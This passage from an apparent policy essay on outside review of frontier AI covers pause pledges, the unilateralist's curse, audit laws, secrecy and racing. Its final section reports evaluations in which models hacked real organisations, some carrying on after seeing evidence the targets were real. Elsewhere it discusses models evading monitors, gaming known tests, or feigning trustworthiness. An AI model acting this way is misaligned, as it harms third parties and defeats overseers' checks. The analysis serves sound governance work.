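A developer can also promise to stop its own project. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

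One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the world may get the same dangerous systems from less careful companies. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when a company is under pressure to break it. The new policy replaces this limit on Anthropic's conduct with more information about that conduct, through published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, including those that METR reviewed.

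No outsider had the power to prevent the change. This is a problem even if the developer acts in good faith, because the people who decide whether to keep a voluntary limit would lose money by keeping it. A promise would be harder to withdraw if the developer needed an outside body's consent to change it, or had to give a year's notice.

### The unilateralist's curse

Anthropic's worry about rivals is an instance of a more general problem that arises even when nobody is greedy or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several well-meaning parties, any of which could take an action that affects everyone. Each party estimates the action's value with some error. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic party decides for the whole group. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the bidder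 who most overestimates the prize tends to win it.

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so the world is better off without it. Five parties judge it independently, each with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A party approves if its estimate is above 0, which requires an error of more than +1. The probability of that is 16%. The probability that at least one of the five approves is

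1 − (1 − 0.159)^5 ≈ 0.58

A single party would take the harmful action 16% of the time. If any one of five parties could act alone, it would happen 58% of the time, and with ten parties, 82%. If a majority of the five had to agree, it would happen only 3% of the time.

The same calculation applies in reverse when each party has a veto. Each party judges an action worth +1 favourably 84% of the time, but at least one party blocks it 58% of the time.

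| Approvals needed from five parties | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one can act) | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (any one can veto) | 0.01% | 58% |

Developers are mostly in the position shown in the first row. If five companies could each train a dangerous model, and four decide that the risk is too high, the fifth can train it anyway. A developer in that position should ask why the other four held back. It should also require an estimate well above zero before it acts. If each of the five acts only when its estimate is above about 0.83, the chance that somebody takes the harmful action falls back to 16%, and they would still take the good action more than 98% of the time.

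The last row also applies to five reviewers who each hold a veto. By the same reasoning, each reviewer should block a project only if they estimate it to be clearly bad, below about −0.83, or should consult the others first. Under their principle of conformity, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that a party become less ready to act alone, or to spoil an action alone, when others in the same position disagree.

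The principle has a drawback, because sometimes the lone dissenter is right. Kelsey held out against a drug that regulators elsewhere had allowed. The figures in the table also depend on all five parties judging equally well. If one reviewer has read Kestrel's training logs and the other four have only typed questions into the finished model, the first probably makes smaller errors and shouldn't defer to the majority.

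The majority result also depends heavily on the parties' errors being independent. If the correlation between any two parties' errors is 0.5, perhaps because they use some of the same tests, a majority approves the harmful action about 11% of the time instead of 3%. If the errors are identical, it does so 16% of the time, the same as a single party. The same 0.5 correlation makes it less harmful to let any party act alone, since the chance that at least one of the five approves falls from 58% to about 41%. As the parties become more alike, the choice of voting rule matters less, because every rule gives results closer to those of a single party deciding.

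### When review teams disagree

Teams shouldn't settle every disagreement by voting. If one team can make Kestrel evade its monitor on demand, then Kestrel can evade its monitor, even if four other teams never saw it happen. Those four should try to repeat the result, and if they succeed, the teams don't need to vote.

Many disputes are about estimates, such as how likely Kestrel is to evade monitoring during a year of internal use. Averaging these estimates is usually better than counting votes, because votes don't distinguish slight doubt from serious alarm. In the example with five parties and independent errors, the average estimate of the harmful action's value is above zero only 1.3% of the time, whereas a majority votes for the action 3% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is above zero about 10% of the time, so averaging doesn't remove errors that the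 parties share either. Averaging also lets a team get its way by exaggerating. Taking the median would prevent that, but it would again lose some of the information about how strongly each team is concerned.

The teams may also agree on how large the risk is but disagree about whether it is worth taking. Expertise in testing models does not give anyone special authority on that question. An elected government, or a body that answers to one, has a better claim to set the acceptable level of risk, and should do so before anyone knows how a particular model scored.

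A two-step rule avoids some of the problems with vetoes. Any one of the five teams could trigger a short pause, but a majority would have to agree to extend it. If nobody changes their mind during the pause, a good project would face a short delay 58% of the time and a long one only 3%. The teams would almost always pause a harmful project, and would extend the pause 97% of the time. A short pause does little harm because it is easy to reverse. Suppose a delay of a few weeks costs $1 billion in total, and the possible disaster would cost $10 trillion. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points.

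### What the law lets outsiders stop

No outside reviewer holds a veto under any of the following measures, although some of them give a public authority the power to act.

| Measure | Status | Role of outside reviewers | Can anyone outside stop a project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | Not the auditor; the state can seek fines |
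| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No compulsory audit | Not a reviewer |
| California SB 813 | Not law when Illinois acted | Would have certified models whose developers applied | No |
| California AB 1405 | Not law when Illinois acted | Would have registered AI auditors and set rules for their conduct | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model | The Commission can have a model taken off the EU market |
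| EU Code of Practice | In use; developers choose whether to sign | Evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Not the evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House, under revision | Audits, and assessment by licensed verifiers | Not the verifier; the Commerce Secretary could |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | External auditor | No |

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement of any American state. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces many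 of the law's other duties to the earlier California and New York laws, which require no such audit.

Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Auditors may see unredacted material, but the developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the report before it goes to the public and the state. The developer also writes the framework it has to follow, so an auditor could confirm that Kestrel's developer followed its own framework even if the danger threshold in that framework was badly chosen.

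The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties are very small compared with the $400 million that Kestrel's developer gains from an early launch, though a public finding against the company could cost it more. Under the Illinois law, a developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If the law had been in force in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to explain why it withdrew its promise to pause, but the law would not have prevented the withdrawal.

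New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as Illinois does. California allows 15 days, according to Levi and colleagues. A quick report can help a government contain an incident, but it comes after the project has gone wrong.

California has considered two other ways to use outside reviewers. Under SB 813, as first proposed, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a developer whose model failed could still have released it. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct.

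The European Commission has more power. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly governs models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

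The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Both exceptions are sensible while reviewers are scarce, but they give a developer some room to argue that it needs no outside evaluation. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it, but only the developer or the Commission can decide to restrict the model.

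In the United States, a comparable power for this purpose has only been proposed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole project or only certain users or purposes.

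The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits on these orders. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime. If Kestrel's developer ignored an order for two months, it could owe $600 million, more than it would gain from the early launch.

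The bill doesn't make clear how close a disaster must be before the secretary can intervene. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A foreseeable risk can be present for years. If courts read the definition broadly, the secretary could intervene early in many projects, but if they require a disaster to be close, the power may come too late to be useful for systems that act quickly. In its statement on the bill, the nonprofit Fathom (2026) asks Congress to let the government press companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

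The bill is still far from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, including Illinois's audit requirement. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Any version that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

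The White House Accord has no such force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A board committee can stop a project, but it belongs to the developer. An external auditor can criticise the company, but the company can legally ignore the criticism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, and a company could abandon it as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause. The accord may still change the companies' behaviour, because a chief executive who breaks a public promise to the president takes a political risk if the president minds.

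### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier (an "independent verification organisation"). The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers.

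The verifier would report at least every six months, and the government and the developer would receive each report at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the explanation was good enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The government could also read the unredacted report, which the state can't do under the Illinois law.

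Fathom argues that a competitive market of verifiers can improve its methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules. That speed is an advantage because a good test may be useless a year later. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. But developers would still choose and pay the verifiers, so competition could reward the ones that find the fewest problems, as it seems to have done with some credit rating agencies.

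The threat of losing a licence would do little to prevent this, because disasters are rare. Suppose a lenient verifier approves a project with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. There is a 90% chance that nothing happens in ten years, in which case the verifier's record looks as good as a strict one's. The government would need a way to find lenient verifiers before a disaster. Under the bill, it could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If it did so at random and often, the scheme would resemble the pollution audits in Gujarat, especially if the government also assigned the verifiers.

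Some developers accept this kind of review, though it is easier to agree on outside review than on giving someone the power to stop a project. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for compulsory third-party reviews in September. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing.

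### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body and a test that developers would eventually have to pass. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* compares the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry regulates itself under federal oversight.

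Developers would at first share their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the test had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before being released in the United States. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update them every three months at first and eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough.

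A compulsory test would let outsiders block a release. It would also remove one of the strongest excuses for releasing a doubtful model, because every developer in the American market would face the same requirement. But a test before release would not cover internal use, where OpenAI's agents caused much of the year's trouble. A slowdown could apply at that earlier stage, though Hassabis's plan would need a clear rule about who may order one and on what evidence.

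The tests are also a problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has supported compulsory pre-release testing since 2023 and welcomed the proposal. A reader commenting on his essay *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* cites Volkswagen, whose cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. If developers know the test in advance, their models may learn to do the same. If the test is secret, a developer that fails may be unable to tell whether it was fair. One solution would be to publish what the test is meant to measure, keep the tasks secret, and let a second body examine them on appeal.

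It is also unclear which developers the veto would cover. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* doubts that Chinese companies would submit to an American body, and notes that China wants a global organisation open to every country. Foreign developers would have to pass the test only if they wanted American customers.

### A public regulator

A government agency could make the decision itself, as the FDA does for medicines. It could legally require developers to give it access, and they could not choose the agency or threaten to hire another. Support for this power now extends beyond safety advocates. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the release of AI models that carry a catastrophic risk.

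The main practical difficulty for a public agency is hiring experts, because public salaries can't match what developers pay. An agency without enough specialists might rely on the developers' own tests, as American aviation regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers examine the project and a public official decides whether to stop it. This seems better than giving both jobs to either one, because a private verifier with a veto could shut down a company without answering to voters, and an agency that lacked good reviewers would have to decide without reliable information.

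### Delay, capture and political misuse

Delaying a launch for review can do harm if it keeps a medical or security tool from people who need it. By the evaluators' AEF-1 standard, Hassabis's 30 days would be barely enough for a serious review. Reviewers could start while the developer is still training the model, so that only the last checks delay the launch. A developer that gives them nothing until the final month is partly responsible for the delay.

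Capture is harder to prevent. The industry would provide most of the money for Hassabis's body, and nearly all of the industry's share would come from a handful of companies. His plan would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, which would help if the largest contributors couldn't choose them. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent. That could expose capture, but Congress would still have to act on the report.

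Politicians could realistically misuse the power to stop a project, either to punish a company they dislike or to protect one they favour. According to ITPro, the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of security concerns. Those concerns may have been sound, but a government could also use export bans for other purposes. Marcus worries about conflicts of interest because the US government has considered taking stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money by stopping its project.

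Under the FRONTIER Act, one political appointee, the secretary of commerce, would decide whether to stop a project. The secretary would have to consult the official in charge of AI security but could act without that official's agreement or a referral from a verifier. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about chip exports. The investigation shows why the person who can stop an AI project should have no financial interest in the industry, even though it is not proof of wrongdoing. The hearings and expiry dates that protect a developer against an unjustified order would not help the public if the secretary ignored a justified warning. Congress could require the secretary to explain in writing, within a few days, any refusal to act on a verifier's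 referral.

Reviewers may also have no reason to care about the benefits they block. If Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, had approved it, she would have been blamed for the harm. But when a reviewer delays a good drug by a year, the patients who die waiting rarely learn that it could have saved them. A reviewer with a veto over AI projects would likewise be blamed more for approving a dangerous project than for blocking a useful one, and so would tend to block too much, whereas a developer's conflict of interest favors going ahead.

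The FRONTIER Act deals with only part of this problem. It directs verifiers to consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier can't demand that the risk be zero. But a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It has no similar reason to avoid false alarms, so the safest course for its business is to report every doubt. The bill also weakens that incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to prevent.

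Public officials could correct for this if they had figures on both false alarms and missed dangers. They could record every warning, the losses the pause caused, and whether later evidence confirmed the danger. They could then ask a verifier to explain its record if its alarms were nearly always wrong or if it never raised any. The record would be incomplete, because nobody can be sure what would have happened if a stopped project had gone ahead. Tests with planted flaws could fill part of the gap if they also included sound models, because the government could then count how often verifiers stopped those by mistake.

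## Does bringing in outsiders make the work more dangerous?

Every outsider who learns how Kestrel works might leak its secrets, and every extra test of a dangerous model is another chance for an accident. Developers cite the risk of leaks as a reason to limit what reviewers may see. Some people go further and argue that one closely guarded project should build the most powerful systems. The strength of these arguments depends mostly on what the outsiders receive.

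### Weights, methods and confidential material

A developer might release Kestrel's weights for anyone to download, or publish the code and scientific ideas behind its training. Or it might show confidential material to a few selected reviewers, who work on the developer's own machines and promise not to share what they learn.

| | What outsiders get | Main danger | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
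| Releasing weights | The model itself | Misuse by anyone who downloads it | No |
| Publishing methods | The recipe, but no working model | Rivals catch up faster | No |
| Confidential review | Supervised access for a few people | Leaks, or theft through a reviewer's account | It can end the access, but the reviewers will remember what they saw |

People who object to outside review often use an argument that applies only to releasing weights. If Kestrel could help someone make a nerve agent, releasing its weights would be reckless, because a user could train away the safeguards and the developer could never recall the copies. These risks are no reason to refuse a reviewer who tests the model in the developer's office and doesn't take a copy.

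Confidential review adds a risk of leaks, and how much it adds depends on how many people already know the secrets. Suppose 500 employees know how the company trained Kestrel, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Twenty equally trustworthy reviewers would raise it to 41%, and 20 reviewers who were each ten times as likely to leak would raise it to 50%. If only 50 employees know the secrets, the chance starts at about 5%, and the less trustworthy reviewers would raise it to 22%. The risk of leaks is therefore a much stronger argument against outside review for a small, secretive project than for a large company whose staff regularly leave for competitors.

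In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judges different kinds of openness separately. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how it makes decisions. He has mixed feelings about disclosing what a system can do, which helps society prepare but may spur rivals on. He worries most that openness about code and science could bring many developers close to the front at the same time.

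Bostrom also argues that outsiders may help safety work more than they help a developer build stronger models. A developer soon notices if a model can't write working code, but a model that would evade its monitor once in a million tasks may look fine for months. Developers can therefore fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, so they need outside review of it more. He would let outside researchers work on safety if the developer can arrange it without disclosing too much sensitive information. METR's team has a similar arrangement at Anthropic.

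### The case for concentrated control

If one project builds the only dangerous system, thieves have fewer targets, and the project has no domestic rival to beat. Only that project would need to stop, so the unilateralist's curse, in which one team goes ahead even though the others think the work is too dangerous, doesn't arise.

Bostrom gives an example of how close competition makes it harder for a team to pause. Suppose a team needs six months to design and test its controls after finishing the rest of the system. A team that is a year ahead can take that time and stay in front, but a team one month ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the controls make a system slower. A team far in front could run a safe version at a hundredth of the speed for a while, but a team in a close race probably could not.

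Publishing Kestrel's training methods would shorten its developer's lead and make such a pause harder. A report that monitoring misses some uses of Kestrel would do neither, because a rival can't use it to build a better model. So developers are right to keep some of what reviewers learn secret, but not all of it.

### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about racing into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping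 on precautions does.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

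*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams, *n*, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose from a reckless design than a team with an even chance.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. When every team knows everyone's, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on how far ahead it is of the runner-up. The leader has to cut precautions until overtaking it would require more risk than the runner-up finds worthwhile. If the two are almost level, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

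The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In all these cases, five teams are more dangerous than two, and less enmity makes everyone safer. But five teams are safer than two if skill matters a great deal (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. The risk is then 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

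More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, so even an accurate review could do harm if it reveals Kestrel's abilities to its rivals. But developers already publish their models' scores, so the two right-hand columns roughly describe their situation. Those columns differ by at most about eight percentage points, much less than the difference between two teams and five when enmity is 1. Reviewers could also keep the most revealing scores private and still publish their judgement of the safeguards.

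The model is a good reason to want fewer competing builders, or friendlier ones, but not fewer reviewers, because reviewers aren't trying to build the system first. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and could remove all of it by slowing down, so in the model a lone team takes every precaution and never causes a disaster. A real lone developer could still misread a score of 55 as 47, and without rivals it might have nobody to point out the mistake.

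### What secrecy costs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about AGI would be bad because it would intensify the race, but he has changed his mind. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that the race is happening anyway, and that secrecy would now mostly keep out the people who could spot a mistake. He guesses that companies usually have a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep it secret for longer.

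During those months, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Some worries would be hard to settle, such as whether a well-behaved system is only pretending to be trustworthy. The officials would hesitate to consult outsiders, who might leak information.

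Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. They did some calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, but based on fewer calculations and more speculation.

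The physicists were right, so the case also shows that a small secret group can correctly answer a question with catastrophic stakes. But it is weak evidence that secret groups usually do, because nobody would have survived to record a fatal mistake. The physicists also had well-tested laws to calculate from, and even so, designers at Los Alamos badly underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion nine years later. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a model will have at the end of its training, so they have a greater need for critics who start from different assumptions.

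Secrecy may also keep out the wrong people. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from Soviet spies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, adds that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. If China's government would learn about an American AGI project through espionage anyway, much of the effect of secrecy would be to keep American legislators and scientists uninformed. Secrecy would still have some use, since a spy who knows that a project exists may fail to steal its weights.

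Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret but give critics almost everything else they need. Companies would publish their internal models' scores and their arguments that the models are safe, and staff could criticise those arguments in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. He thinks such measures would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking for danger.

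With ten thousand researchers, though, at least one would almost certainly leak something each year at the leak rate in the Kestrel example. Access on that scale therefore makes sense only for material that would do little harm if leaked or misused. That rules out a model that can break into computer networks, even behind a monitored interface, until its safeguards have proved reliable. A few dozen well-chosen reviewers could see the more dangerous material, while thousands of outsiders could still read a published safety argument and look for flaws in it.

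### One project or several

The strongest version of concentrated control would merge all the leading developers in the United States and allied countries. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare how such a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

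A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the single project might still compete, and governments could restrain separate companies by regulating them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and to try to look more responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025, though only the public ones.

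If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a bigger lead over China and so have more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might respond by pooling its own. And if the government had justified the merged project as a way to beat China, stopping it would be politically harder.

A single project would be easier to guard in some respects, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and the government would probably protect it better. But it would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it were larger than all the separate companies combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than they had.

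Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rival, would have less need to sell its best systems, and would work closely with the government. They worry that a small group could use it to seize power. For example, someone might secretly train the system to serve one person, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect this. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but once the project was powerful enough, it might ignore them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

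Supporters of a merger could reply that a thief needs to succeed against only one project. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of five equally advanced projects. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. A single project would be safer even if its fame doubled the chance of theft to 20%. This reply is weaker if the projects are unequal, since a thief who robs the least advanced one gets an inferior model. It also assumes that the government can't bring every project up to a high standard of security, which Hadshar and Davidson think it could. They admit that they are not security experts and may be wrong.

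A similar reply is that more projects mean more chances of disaster, even if each is as careful as a single project would have been. On this view, building a powerful system is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains a few black ones. A black ball might be a system that escapes control, or a leader who misuses it. If 2% of the balls are black, a single project has a 2% chance of drawing one, but five projects have an almost 10% chance of drawing at least one.

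However, the risk depends on the number of dangerous systems, not the number of companies. One project that trains five generations of Kestrel also takes the risk five times. If one of five projects fails, the other four may be able to contain the damage, but a single project would have no equal to stop it. In this example, several projects would be the better choice if a failure at a single project did more than about five times as much harm as a failure at one of the five.

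Rival projects may not be able to contain each other, though. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom warned that systems built from the same code could all share a flaw, and that there is no guarantee that several powerful systems would keep each other in check or act in people's interests. Building five systems with a shared flaw would effectively be a single trial with five copies of the result.

The disagreement depends largely on which disaster seems more likely. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do, and say that someone more worried about this might reach the opposite conclusion. They also thought it feasible to regulate racing between Western companies. But Congress still hasn't passed a binding law on the subject, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Several badly regulated projects are therefore a more realistic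 alternative to a single project than several well-regulated ones. However, a government that can't regulate five companies may also run a single project badly.

Forethought's note argues that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One accountable project might be much safer than five reckless ones, but if the single project were a secret monopoly, five well-regulated companies might be much safer.

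### When outside tests caused harm

Adding reviewers can increase the risk of an accident even though it doesn't add builders. Reviewers who run a dangerous model, instead of reading about it, can cause an accident themselves, as happened to four developers in 2026.

Irregular, a security contractor, builds imitation computer networks where AI models can practise hacking without hurting anyone. That summer it emerged that some of these networks were connected to the real internet. Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real computer systems during tests. Irregular said that the three cases came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google later turned out to be the fourth developer affected, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue,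 seven weeks apart* (2026).

Anthropic gave the most detail. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, the models had compromised a total of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected, so the models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

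Some of them had reason to doubt it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across evidence that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. A newer model stopped when it recognised where it was, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. That is encouraging, but testers can't rely on a model's judgement while they are still testing it.

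In a similar case, one of Meta's models exploited a security flaw in an outside company's system during an evaluation, as Maundrill reported in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (2026). Nobody had properly closed the test environment. Meta said that a setup error had given the model internet access, and Irregular stressed that the model had not broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky software.

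These incidents are a good argument for more careful tests, but a weaker one for keeping tests inside the developer. The much larger attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran itself. Whether the developer or a contractor ran the test, the danger came from giving a capable model a hacking task with fewer safeguards than usual. Using a contractor did add a problem, because two organisations shared responsibility for the isolation and each could assume, as Scott Sagan's guards did, that the other had checked it.

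Sharing a contractor also meant that a single fault in Irregular's test environments affected four competing developers, even though they had separate staff, models and safety teams. If they had hired different contractors, there might have been just as many faults in total, but any one fault would have been less likely to affect all four.

The breaches at Anthropic went back to April, but the company found them only in late July, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told them that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said an ordinary security company could face lawsuits and regulators after mistakes like these.

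Irregular says it told all four developers in late July, but they disclosed their cases publicly at separate times over about seven weeks, with Google last. When Martin asked on 7 August whether any other clients were affected, Irregular declined to say, although by its own later account it had already told Google. A contractor may have good reasons to keep a client's secrets, but the public then can't rely on it for information about that client or about the contractor's own mistakes.

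Irregular published an account of the failure and how it was fixing it on 14 August. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, dismissed the account as heavy on "marketing spin", and The Blaze notes that it gave no total number of attacks. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. A halt makes sense while a company finds out what went wrong. If the halt lasted, the company would lose outside evidence about one of its models' most dangerous abilities and would still run much the same risk in its own tests.

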